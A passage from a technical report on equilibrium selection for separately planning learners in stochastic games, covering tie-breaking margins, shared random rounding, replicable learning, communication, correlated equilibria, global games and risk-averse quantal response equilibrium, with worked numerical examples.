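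A tie-breaking rule works when the players know the game. Wang and Sandholm point out in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002) that players who receive independent noisy payoffs may never see a tie. If one player estimates (L,L) at 0.83 and (R,R) at 0.77, and the other estimates them at 0.79 and 0.81, neither has a tie to break, so the first chooses L and the second chooses R.

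The players could instead apply the ordering to all equilibria and pick L whenever (L,L) is an equilibrium of the learned game. In the original two-route game this almost eliminates the mismatch, because mismatched choices never succeed, so any positive estimate for (L,L) makes it an equilibrium. But the players would also pick L if (L,L) succeeded with probability 0.1 and (R,R) with probability 0.8, and would get 0.09 instead of 0.72.

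A margin is a compromise between these two conventions. Suppose each player picks L unless its estimate for R is more than 0.05 higher. If both routes succeed with probability 0.8 and each player makes 1,000 calls per pair, the difference between a player's two estimates has a standard error of about 0.018. Each player then picks R about 0.26% of the time, and the chance of a mismatch falls from one half to about 0.5%. When R is better by less than 0.05, the players lose at most about 0.045 by using the margin, apart from rare sampling errors.

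But if R is better by exactly 0.05, each player's estimates are equally likely to fall on either side of the margin, and the players mismatch half the time no matter how much data they have. Every selection rule jumps somewhere, and the margin only moves the jump from a difference of 0 to one of 0.05. The margin is still useful because exact ties often arise from a symmetry in the game, while a difference of exactly 0.05 usually doesn't.

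### Tolerances that shrink

Wang and Sandholm use a margin that shrinks as the players learn. Their method is for team games, in which all players have the same expected payoff. In each state, the players build a "virtual game" in which a joint action has payoff 1 if its estimated value is within this margin of the best, and 0 otherwise. This removes the inferior equilibria, but the players still have to coordinate on one of the good ones.

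The tolerance has to shrink to zero, or the players would go on treating inferior actions as optimal. It also has to shrink more slowly than the estimation error, or sampling noise would keep breaking true ties. With N samples of every joint action in every state, the error is of order √(ln ln N / N), so a tolerance of N^(−1/4) shrinks slowly enough. Ignoring constants, this tolerance is about seven times the error at 10,000 samples and about twenty times at a million.

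To coordinate in the virtual game, each player draws a random sample from the recent joint actions and plays a best response to it. Once the sample shows the others playing their parts of an optimal equilibrium, the player keeps to its own part. Wang and Sandholm prove that play converges to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team game with finitely many states and actions.

Wang and Sandholm illustrate the difficulty with a three-player game in which each player has three actions. The players get 10 if they all choose the same action, 5 if they all choose different ones and −20 otherwise. The game has three optimal equilibria and six inferior ones. Wang and Sandholm report that no earlier method was sure to find an optimal equilibrium.

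Their players need to observe each other's actions. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2021) removes this requirement and still guarantees convergence, in a probabilistic sense, to team-optimal strategies.

Players who plan a team game separately could combine a shrinking tolerance with Boutilier's ordering. In any fixed game, they would all eventually identify the same set of optimal joint actions and choose the first in the ordering. But no number of samples would be enough for every game. At 10,000 samples the tolerance is 0.1, and in a game where R is better by exactly 0.1, the players would still disagree half the time.

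### Following a path from a common starting point

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection (1988) relies on a method called the linear tracing procedure. *Two Simple Proofs of the Feasibility of the Linear Tracing Procedure* (2000) describes selection theories and the notion of risk dominance as heavily dependent on it.

The procedure starts from a common prior, a guess about how each player will behave. Each player computes a best response to the prior. The procedure then tracks an equilibrium through a series of games in which the others follow the prior with weight 1−t and their current strategies with weight t, as t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 1 the prior has no weight, so the result is an equilibrium of the original game.

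Suppose the common prior in the two-route game is that each player picks L with probability 0.6. If q_L and q_R are the success probabilities of (L,L) and (R,R), L is the best response at the start when 0.6·q_L exceeds 0.4·q_R. It stays the best response as t rises, because the other player's current strategy also favours L. The procedure therefore selects (L,L) unless q_R is more than 1.5 times q_L, so the prior has the same effect as a margin. With a prior of 0.5, the procedure selects the route with the higher estimate, and ties cause the same problem as before.

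Jean-Jacques Herings and Ronald Peeters extended the procedure to stochastic games in *Stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (2004), with an algorithm that converges for almost all such games. They study selection because the number of equilibria is "overwhelming". The procedure can be extended in more than one way. For example, the mixture of prior and current strategies could be drawn once for the whole game or again in every period, and the best responses can differ between the two. In *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games*, Herings and Peeters compare several definitions and show that only one is consistent with Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for games in standard form. A 2025 conference talk, *A Stochastic Linear Tracing Procedure to Select a Proper Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, presents another version, which selects from a narrower class of equilibria.

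An agreement to "use the tracing procedure" is therefore incomplete. The players also need the same prior and the same version of the procedure.

### Rounding with a shared random offset

Another approach is to make the players' learned games identical by rounding their estimates to a common grid. Each player then runs the same deterministic solver on the rounded game. If the rounded games agree, both players compute the same profile, and the guarantees for a single planner apply again.

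Rounding to a fixed grid fails when a true value lies on a boundary between two cells, because the players' estimates may fall on different sides. To avoid depending on where the true values lie, the players can shift the grid by a random offset that they draw together before seeing any data.

Suppose the cells have width w and two players' estimates of the same probability differ by d, where d is less than w. The boundaries are equally likely to fall anywhere, so the chance that one of them separates the two estimates is d/w. If the game has K estimated probabilities and none of them differs by more than d between the players, the chance that at least one pair is separated is at most

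K·d/w.

The two-route game has K = 4 estimates, one for each pair of choices. With w = 0.1, the players solve different games with probability at most 4 × 0.005/0.1, or 20%, when d = 0.005, and at most 2% when d = 0.0005. These values of d correspond roughly to 10,000 and a million calls per estimate, after which two independent estimates of a probability of 0.8 differ on average by about 0.0045 and 0.00045, respectively.

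Rounding also reduces accuracy. Replacing each estimate with the midpoint of its cell moves the estimate by up to 0.05. That changes payoffs by up to 0.045, so a player could gain up to 0.09 by deviating from the chosen equilibrium, not counting sampling error. Cells of width 0.01 reduce this maximum gain to 0.009, but the players' estimates must then be ten times closer together for the same chance of agreement, which takes a hundred times as many samples.

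For any given offset, the players' rule still jumps at the cell boundaries, which is consistent with the result that every selection rule jumps. But the players choose the random offset independently of the game, so for every game the true values are unlikely to be close to a jump.

Parada, Zhao and Chang (2026), in *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits*, use the same device in a cooperative problem without states. Several players repeatedly choose actions from a continuous range, and the average reward changes smoothly with their joint action. To divide the range into a grid, they need to estimate how steeply the reward can change, and they must all arrive at the same grid without communicating. With a fixed rounding rule, two players can disagree with a probability close to one half regardless of the number of samples. With a shared random offset, the chance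 that M players disagree is at most

17m·√(ln(A)/E),

where m is the number of coarse intervals per dimension, E is the number of samples per cell and A = 4M(2m)^(Md) for actions with d dimensions. For two players with one-dimensional actions and m = 3, this bound falls below 1 only after about 14,700 samples per cell, and below 1% only after about 147 million. The actual chance may be much lower, but Parada and colleagues' simulations leave out the rounding step, so they provide no evidence about it.

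### Replicable learning

Computer scientists have studied the same method as a way to make research results reproducible. Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced a formal definition in *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022). An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs with the same internal randomness but fresh samples produce identical outputs with probability at least 1−ρ. Two players who plan separately with a shared random seed are in the same position as these two runs. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes the internal randomness as a seed that the two runs share.

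Replicably estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This follows from the rounding argument, because the cells can be about τ wide, the estimates must then agree to within about ρτ, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of ρτ. If an algorithm rounds T estimates, *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) recommends allowing each a failure probability of ρ/T.

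In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023) applied the method to one-player decision processes. In their introductory example, two runs of an ordinary learning algorithm on the same grid produce different strategies, one more likely to reach a goal on the left and the other a goal on the right. The difference is often harmless for a single player because both strategies are nearly optimal.

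Eaton and colleagues' replicable algorithm repeatedly updates the value of each action and rounds the estimated average value of the next state. It needs at most about |S|²|A|²/ρ² times as many samples as the ordinary version, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In their experiments it needed far fewer samples than the theory suggests. They found that rounding the transition probabilities instead would require many more samples. In a game with 100 states and four joint actions, the players would have to agree on 39,600 probabilities. K·d/w would then stay below 2% only if their estimates differed by less than about one two-millionth of a cell.

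Later work has reduced the number of samples needed for one player. For problems with few steps, *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) gives an algorithm that explores without a simulator and needs on the order of |S|²|A| samples, where the best previous bound was |S|⁷|A|⁷. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related property that limits how many different strategies an algorithm can produce. Two players whose solvers return strategies from a short list could still end up with different ones.

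No version for general stochastic games appears to have been published as of December 2026. The work by Parada and colleagues is the closest, and it has no changing state. For games with a known last step, however, a short argument shows that the method of Eaton and colleagues carries over:

1. At the last step only the known rewards matter, so the players have the same payoff table in each state. The same deterministic solver gives them the same equilibrium and the same values.
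2. At the step before, each player uses fresh samples to estimate the average of those values after every joint action and rounds the estimates with the common offset. If the rounded numbers agree, the players again have identical tables and compute the same equilibrium.
3. They repeat this until they reach the first step.

In a game with two players, 100 states, four joint actions and ten steps, the players round 7,200 numbers. Each one can still produce a mismatch, and the rounding errors add up over the steps. The method also doesn't directly produce an MPE of a discounted game whose states form loops. If γ = 0.9, the players could stop after 44 steps, because later rewards carry less than 1% of the total weight, but their strategies would then depend on the period as well as the state.

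### Sending data, a game or an equilibrium

Players who can communicate after sampling have simpler options. The table compares them for a game with two players, two actions each and 100 states:

| What the players send | Numbers sent | What the receivers must trust | What they must still agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their sample counts | 39,600 by each player | Every player's report | A solver |
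| One learned game | 39,600 by one player | The sender's data | A solver |
| One equilibrium | 200 by one player | The sender's data, solver and choice | Who announces |

Of these options, only pooling the data also makes the estimates more accurate. Players who pool their data or receive one broadcast game still need the same deterministic solver, but announcing an equilibrium removes this requirement.

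A receiver can partly check an announced equilibrium by fixing the other players' announced strategies in its own learned game and solving the resulting one-player problem. If it could gain at most κ there by deviating from its own announced strategy, and no payoff in its learned game is wrong by more than η, then it could gain at most κ + 2η in the true game. This protects the receiver from a false claim of equilibrium, but a sender can still choose the equilibrium that suits it best. In the exit game, each firm would want to announce that the other leaves. If both do so at once, they are no better off than before.

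If players have identical lists of equilibria, one player can tell the others which equilibrium to play by sending its number on the list. Seven bits are enough to identify one of the 127 equilibria in the smallest investment game that Iskhakov and colleagues solved, and 28 bits are enough for the game with 193 million. If the players have learned different games, they have no common list, so the sender would have to describe the strategies.

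Players can also send messages through their actions. When players can see each other's actions but not each other's rewards, Parada and colleagues let each player use its last exploratory action in a cell to encode the average reward it found there. The other players decode this number, so M players can pool their data using one action each. This relies on a continuous range of actions, which allows a single action to encode a precise number.

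Players need to communicate more when each knows only its own payoffs. Goldberg and Pastink (2018), in *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, study two-player games played once, with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Without messages, the players can guarantee that neither could gain more than 0.75 by deviating, but they cannot guarantee a bound as low as 0.5. If one player can send messages but not receive them, they can guarantee a bound of 0.5, but no smaller bound that holds for every n.

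To limit the possible gain to 0.5, the row player picks an arbitrary row i that both players know in advance. The column player announces its best response, j, and plays it. The row player then plays i half the time and its best response to j the other half, so each player is playing a best response at least half the time. With two-way messages whose length grows only as a power of ln n, Goldberg and Pastink reduce the possible gain to about 0.438. The players can do better by exchanging their whole payoff tables, but this takes about n² numbers. These guarantees cover the worst possible game, and many games are easier.

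A central sender may be able to coordinate a large group with a message much shorter than the full plan. In *Coordination Complexity* (2015), a coordinator simulates how drivers would adjust their routes and broadcasts a compressed record of the approximate traffic on each road. Each driver works out a route from this record and their own start and destination. When there are many drivers, the message's length depends mainly on the number of roads and the accuracy required.

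### Public signals and correlated equilibrium

Players can also coordinate by observing the same random event, such as a coin toss. Suppose both players in the two-route game take L after heads and R after tails. They always match, and neither can gain by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. In the exit game, the firms can use a coin toss to decide which one leaves.

These are examples of correlated equilibria, in which a random device recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. When the signal is public, like the coin, the recommendations after each outcome form an ordinary equilibrium.

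Players who share a coin must still agree on which action follows heads. If one takes L after heads and R after tails, and the other does the reverse, they will mismatch every time, which is worse than tossing separate coins. There are also many correlated equilibria, since any rule that assigns a matching pair to each outcome is one, including the rule that both always take L. Players who compute a correlated equilibrium separately therefore have the same selection problem as before.

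*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) solves this by having the players learn the correlated equilibrium together, so that they all end up with the same numbered list of recommended plays. At each later step, the players all receive the same random number and each plays its part of the entry with that number, so they need no further messages.

### Learning a common equilibrium during play

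Three methods from 2026 are designed to influence which equilibrium the players reach while they interact. The methods differ in what the players need to know about each other.

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each player send one bit per round, meaning "content" or "discontent". The players see the state and their own rewards but don't know the rules of the game. They try out combinations of deterministic Markov strategies at random and estimate both their payoff from each combination and the best payoff they could get against the others' strategies. A player that could gain more than its tolerance by deviating always signals discontent. Otherwise, in the simplest case, it signals content with probability

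ξ^(C−U),

where U is its payoff, C is a number at least as large as any possible payoff, and ξ is between 0 and 1. The probability that everyone is content is the product of these terms, so it depends on the sum of the payoffs. It is zero for combinations that aren't approximate equilibria and highest for the best equilibrium. After exploring, the players commit to the combination that most often had everyone's endorsement. Other measures of welfare, such as the product of the payoffs, need only a different exponent.

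In the two-route game with success probabilities of 0.81 and 0.79, C = 1 and ξ = 0.01, both players signal content in about 8.2% of the rounds in which they play (L,L) and 7.0% of those in which they play (R,R). A smaller ξ raises the ratio of these two rates but lowers both. With ξ = 10⁻¹⁰, both players signal content 2.3 times as often when they play (L,L) as when they play (R,R), but only in about one of every 260,000 rounds of (L,L).

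The bits also help when the routes are equally good. If the players endorse only rounds in which their choices match, each can count its own choices in those rounds, and both will find the same majority, though which route wins is random.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected total loss compared with the best equilibrium grows at most logarithmically with time, apart from approximation terms. But the exploration may take very long. With two players and two actions each, there are 64 combinations of deterministic strategies in a game with three states and about a trillion in one with twenty. The method also excludes randomised equilibria and depends on players signalling honestly. In the exit game, for example, a firm could signal discontent whenever it is the one that leaves.

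*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies players who improve their strategies in small steps. These players usually end at an equilibrium close to where they started, and the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. In the paper's method, a player also considers how its current strategy will affect the other players' future learning, which requires a model of how they update their strategies.

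Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the additional term enlarges the region from which learning is sure to reach a chosen equilibrium, provided that the term pulls the players towards that equilibrium when they are near it. The term can also shift the point where learning stops, so they phase it out once the players are close to the chosen equilibrium.

In a stag hunt, ordinary learning reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the 441 starting points on a grid. The new method reached it from 42.6%, a substantial improvement but still less than half. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, methods that included the effect on other players cooperated in 32% to 37% of runs, compared with 8% for ordinary learning. Phasing out the term made almost no difference in the stag hunt, with success rates of 42.5% with it and 41.25% without. The results with neural networks were noisier.

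In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), the players don't need messages or a model of each other's learning. They keep their strategies fixed for a batch of periods and estimate the value of each action. Each player then updates the values it uses to choose actions, moving them a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates. With α = 1, it would switch to its new best response immediately.

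Suppose the players in the two-route game are mismatched, with player 1 on L and player 2 on R. Player 1's values are 0.5 for L and 0.4 for R, while player 2's are 0.6 for R and 0.3 for L. From each batch, both players estimate that their own route is worth 0 and the other 0.72. If both switched at once, they would still be mismatched. With α = 0.1, player 1's values after two batches are about 0.41 for L and 0.46 for R, so it switches. Player 2's are about 0.49 for R and 0.38 for L, so it stays. Player 1 switched first because its preference was weaker, and the players now match on R.

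Martucci and colleagues prove that their method converges in weakly acyclic games if the batches are large enough. In these games, every starting point has some sequence of best responses, made by one player at a time, that leads to an equilibrium. The two-route game meets this condition because either player can end a mismatch by switching. The players keep exploring with a fixed probability, so the result is an equilibrium among strategies that include this exploration.

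The choice of α changes the equilibria's basins of attraction, but not which equilibria exist. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma with a memory of one period, Martucci and colleagues found that slower updating can favour either a strategy that cooperates until someone defects or one that always defects, depending on how much the action values differ. A designer therefore can't assume that learners that update more slowly will be more cooperative.

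### When the strategies never settle

These methods rely on structure in the game, extra information or a favourable starting point. In general, learning is not guaranteed to reach an MPE. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) describes what learning does guarantee when the players' strategies keep changing.

Their guarantee concerns the long-run record of states and strategy profiles. Suppose someone draws a state and a profile from this record. A player sees the state and chooses whether to follow the profile or take some fixed action now and return to the profile next period. If no player can gain on average from a fixed action in any state that occurs, D'Andrea and Light call the record a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. If such a record contains only one profile and every state occurs, that profile is an MPE.

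Players reach this condition if they learn to have no regret in each state and can evaluate their current joint strategy accurately. Having no regret means that, in hindsight, no single action would have done better on average than the player's actual choices. D'Andrea and Light prove that two common types of algorithm meet these requirements in any finite discounted game. For one of them, the remaining average gain shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes. Conversely, they prove that for each equilibrium of this kind, some learning process with these two properties converges to it, so the two properties alone cannot guarantee anything stronger.

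The resulting set can be much larger than the set of MPEs. In one of their examples, two players decide whether to pay for an investment that makes a good state more likely. In the bad state, the three MPEs are for only the first player to invest, for only the second to invest, and for each to invest with probability one half. The long-run record may instead alternate between profiles in which one player invests with probability two thirds and the other doesn't invest. Starting from the bad state, the players' normalised payoff then averages about 0.19, compared with 0.25 in each MPE.

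In the original two-route game, the no-regret condition rules out a permanent mismatch. The payoffs from always picking L and always picking R add up to 0.72 whatever the other player does, so the better of the two is at least 0.36, and a player without regret must get at least that much. Two players who learn this way are therefore guaranteed half the best payoff in the long run, which they could also get by tossing separate coins. This guarantee disappears with ten players who must all take the same route. If they split five against five every time, no player would have done better by always taking the other route, so they can keep getting 0 without regret.

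## Making the equilibrium unique through private noise or smoothed choice

Players who can't agree on a selection rule or exchange messages might still coordinate if there were only one equilibrium. One main way to achieve this is for each player to take into account that the others have different data. The other is to replace exact best responses with choices that shift gradually as payoffs change.

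### Private estimates as signals

A separate planner usually solves its learned game as if every other player had learned the same one. A more careful planner would account for the possibility that the others drew different samples. It would then face a game of incomplete information, in which a strategy assigns an action to every estimate the player might obtain. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games of this kind, where chance draws the payoffs and each player observes them with a private error.

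Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through one of their examples. Two players decide whether to invest, and a player's payoff is:

| | The other invests | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |

If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria without randomisation, one in which both invest and one in which neither does. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if it is below 0, not investing is always better.

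Now suppose that all values of θ are equally likely in advance, and that each player sees θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average. It believes that the other player's signal is normal with mean x and standard deviation √2·σ. If the other player invests only when its signal is above a cutoff k, investing is therefore worth

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

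where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The second term is the probability that the other player doesn't invest.

A player with a negative signal should not invest, even if it is certain that the other will. So a player with a signal just above 0 knows the other has almost an even chance of staying out. If σ is 0.1, this makes investing a losing choice for any signal below 0.148. Both players can work this out, so investing is also a losing choice below 0.245, then 0.314, then 0.363, and so on.

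The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where investing is certainly right. The two sequences meet at 1/2, because a player whose signal equals the common cutoff k expects a payoff of k − 1/2 from investing, which is zero only when k is 1/2. The only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above 1/2, however small σ is.

At the cutoff, a player thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not, which is the belief behind risk dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes, even though it can be worse for both. If θ is 0.4, accurately informed players stay out and get 0, although each would get 0.4 if both invested.

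Better data does not remove this problem. Suppose σ is 0.02 and both players see 0.4. Each is more than 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, more than 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this, and so on for three rounds. Both could reasonably invest if it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, but Morris and Shin show that no finite number of such rounds is enough.

The cutoff of 1/2 also assumes that players care only about average payoffs. At θ = 0.6, investing yields 0.6 if the other player invests and −0.4 if not. If these are equally likely, investing has a higher average payoff than not investing, but a cautious player may prefer the certain 0. *Playing it Safe* (2023) gives a condition on payoffs under which the risk-dominant action stays the same no matter how much more cautious the players become.

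### Private noise in the two-route game

In an earlier version of the two-route game, the success probability was t for (L,L), 1 − t for (R,R) and 0.3 for mismatched choices. A player who picks L instead of R gains 0.9(t − 0.3) if the other picks L and 0.9(t − 0.7) if the other picks R. These gains are 0.36 times the gains from investing when θ = (t − 0.3)/0.4. Players who estimate t with small private errors should therefore pick L when their estimate is above 0.5 and R when it is below.

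Choosing the equilibrium with the higher estimated payoff gives the same rule. Private noise gives players a reason to follow it without an agreement, so it can prevent disagreements caused by different solvers, but not those caused by different samples. For a given θ, each player invests with probability Φ((θ − 1/2)/σ), independently of the other. If θ is 0.52 and σ is 0.02, the players make different choices 27% of the time. If θ is exactly 1/2, they do so half the time, whatever σ is.

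The argument also depends on there being, for each action, some cases in which that action is certainly right. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) state the condition in terms of a continuous path through the space of possible games. The selected action must be risk-dominant all along the path and dominant somewhere on it.

The original two-route game doesn't meet this condition if the players know that mismatched choices never succeed. Whatever they learn about the other two probabilities, a player who expects the other to pick R should never pick L. Even with private noise, both players picking L regardless of the data is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both picking R.

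Larger games need more structure. Morris and Shin describe a general uniqueness result by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner for games in which players can rank their actions and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They also report examples, one with two players and four actions each and another with three players and two actions each, in which the noise leaves one equilibrium but the shape of its distribution determines which. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) explains, citing work by Veiel, that chains of best responses can sometimes run in a circle instead of ending at a single profile. Because the equilibrium can depend on the noise distribution, separate planners would have to agree on a model of each other's errors, which in a stochastic game are errors in a whole table of estimates.

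### Public information and other beliefs

Shared data can bring back the equilibria that private noise removed. Suppose the players also see a public estimate y of θ, with a normal error of standard deviation τ. Morris and Shin show that the equilibrium is unique for every y if

(σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

When the private errors are much smaller than the public error, this requires σ to be at most about 3.5τ². If public information becomes ten times as accurate, private information must become a hundred times as accurate to preserve uniqueness.

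If the players in the version of the two-route game with probabilities t and 1 − t share the results of 1,000 simulator calls at (L,L), each also needs about 51,000 private calls to guarantee a unique equilibrium. Players who pool all their data have no private results, so they still need a selection rule.

Public information strongly influences players' choices even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the left side of the condition is 5, below its limit of about 6.28, and the public estimate is 1/3. Players then invest only if their overall estimate of θ, which combines the public and private signals, is above about 0.9. They treat the public estimate as evidence about both θ and what the other player will do.

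*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports the objection that interaction generates public information, for example through market prices. This objection also applies to stochastic games, because all players watch the same sequence of states. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows that the usual cutoff equilibrium can disappear when players share information privately. It also cites a laboratory study in which people behaved almost the same with common and private information, so the distinction may matter less for people than the theory suggests.

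Other kinds of uncertainty can also make the equilibrium unique. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, finds a unique equilibrium when the players start from sufficiently different beliefs. Kuhle also finds that a public signal can produce uniqueness if it is precise enough, which qualifies the objection about shared data. According to *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), there can also be a single equilibrium when players don't know how accurate the private signals are, provided that the signals might be very inaccurate. This could apply to planners who don't know how many samples the others drew.

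A deeper objection is that small errors of another form can select the other equilibrium. An action is rationalisable if a player could justify it by some chain of reasonable beliefs about what the others will do. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves that some small change in beliefs can make any such action the only rationalisable one. When θ is known to be 0.6, both players must invest under some nearby beliefs, and neither should under others. The only predictions that hold after every small change are those already true of all rationalisable strategies.

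Their theorem assumes that almost anything about the payoffs might be in doubt. Penta (2013) argues that this is often too demanding a test. For example, players who know that mismatched choices never succeed have ruled out some of the doubts the theorem relies on. When players draw samples, the form of the noise is also partly known, because the errors come from a specified number of simulator calls. This supports using the global-games calculation here, but only if the players know each other's sampling procedures.

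### Games that continue

A stochastic game can have several equilibria even when the game in each period has only one. In a 2010 paper on dynamic global games with exit, Sylvain Chassang studied cooperation between players who can leave a continuing relationship. Chassang found that private noise narrows the range of equilibria and makes the payoffs from miscoordination more important, though it does not always leave a single equilibrium, unlike in the two-action game played once.

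The following example, constructed for this report, shows why. In every period, two players decide whether to stay or exit, and the game ends when either exits. A player who stays receives θ for that period if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other exits. A player who exits receives 0. Each period has a new θ, which is close to 0.3 in 98% of periods and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5. Each player observes θ with a tiny private error.

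Let V be the normalised payoff a player expects from the next period onwards. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.1θ + 0.9V if the other stays and 0.1(θ − 1) if the other exits. A player who thinks these equally likely is indifferent at

θ = 0.5 − 4.5V.

If the players expect to exit in ordinary periods, V is about 0.0025 and the cutoff is 0.49, so they do exit when θ is near 0.3. If they expect to stay, V is about 0.30 and the cutoff is −0.83, so they stay. Private noise determines what they do today for a given V, but two values of V are consistent with their later behaviour.

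In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove an even broader negative result for repeated games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure alone, some small change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalisable ones.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Smoothed choice removes the sudden switch from one action to another. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. A common version is the logit rule, under which player i picks action a with probability proportional to

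exp(Uᵢ(a)/ε),

where Uᵢ(a) is the expected payoff of a against the others' strategies. A larger ε makes choices more random. As ε falls towards zero, the player concentrates on its best responses. The same rule results from maximising the expected payoff plus ε times the entropy of the player's strategy, a measure of its randomness.

In a symmetric two-route game where a match is worth A and a mismatch 0, let x and y be the probabilities with which the players pick L. The logit rule gives

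2x − 1 = tanh(A(2y − 1)/(2ε)),

and the same equation with x and y exchanged. Even randomisation always solves both equations. The slope of the right-hand side, as a function of 2y − 1, is A/(2ε) at even randomisation and smaller elsewhere. If ε is at least A/2, the curve is too flat to cross the diagonal again and the solution is unique. If ε is smaller, there are two more solutions.

With A = 0.72, the equilibrium is unique only when ε is at least 0.36. At ε = 0.3, there are three equilibria, in which each player picks L with probability 0.83, 0.5 or 0.17. Quantal response equilibrium can therefore also leave several equilibria to choose from unless choices are quite random, and how random they must be depends on the payoffs.

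### Adding caution

*Risk-averse* quantal response equilibrium makes the condition independent of the payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, introduced it mainly to make equilibria easier to compute. Each player imagines an adversary who can change the other player's strategy, but pays a penalty for moving it far from the real one. Player i chooses πᵢ to minimise

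max over p of [ −uᵢ(πᵢ, p) − D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ ] + εᵢ · ν(πᵢ).

Here uᵢ(πᵢ, p) is player i's expected payoff if the other player uses p, and D measures how far p is from the other player's actual strategy. A larger τᵢ penalises the adversary less for changing p, which makes the player more cautious. The function ν penalises predictable strategies, for example through negative entropy, and εᵢ sets the weight of ν.

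Mazumdar and colleagues found that players can compute such equilibria efficiently when their caution and randomness satisfy a condition that doesn't involve the payoffs. Some parameters that meet this condition also reproduced people's average strategies to within 1% in thirteen laboratory games. They note that their result doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, supplied conditions for uniqueness, and Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weakened them. For two standard choices of the penalties D and ν, the 2026 paper proves that a two-player game played once has a unique equilibrium of this kind whenever

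16·ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

If both players use the same ε and τ, this requires ετ > 1/4. Choices are mostly random when payoffs are small relative to ε, and caution has more influence when payoffs are large.

The symmetric two-route game shows that this limit cannot be lowered in general when ν is negative entropy. A calculation like the one for the logit rule shows that even randomisation has rivals when

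ε < (A/2)(1 − τA/2).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, 1/(4τ), at A = 1/τ. So for any ετ below 1/4, some two-route game has several equilibria of this kind.

### Why the equilibrium moves gradually

The two players and their imagined adversaries form a four-player game. Let z be the list of all four strategies, and let F(z) contain the derivatives of each participant's cost with respect to its own strategy. The game is strongly monotone if some m > 0 satisfies

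(z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) ≥ m‖z − z′‖²

for every z and z′. The payoff tables cancel from the left-hand side, because whatever a player gains through its table, its adversary loses. Only the penalties remain, which is why the condition does not depend on the payoffs.

At an equilibrium z, nobody can lower their own cost, so (z − z′) · F(z) cannot be positive for any z′. If z′ is also an equilibrium, the same holds with z and z′ swapped. Adding the two inequalities shows that the left side above is at most zero, so strong monotonicity implies z = z′.

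If z and z′ belong to two games whose payoffs differ by at most d, the same addition leaves a term that depends on d. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and Mazumdar obtain

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2(√|A₁| + √|A₂|) · d/m,

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, the equilibrium moves by at most about 5.7d/m.

This solves one part of the problem of planning separately. If all players use the same penalties and have accurate estimates, their solutions all lie close to the same profile, and so does the combined profile. The accuracy they need doesn't depend on how close the game is to a tie. No rule that selects exact equilibria has this property, because every such rule is discontinuous at some game.

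*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the jump with a game that pays 1 if both players pick the first action, α if both pick the second, and 0 otherwise. Standard rules switch from the first action to the second as α rises above 1.

They contrast this with risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which they describe as unique by construction because each player's objective is strongly concave (it curves downwards everywhere). Strong concavity gives each player one best response to any given strategy, but it does not rule out several equilibria. In their example with α = 1, the logit rule has three equilibria whenever ε is below 1/2. Uniqueness also requires a joint condition on both players, such as strong monotonicity.

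### From one decision to a stochastic game

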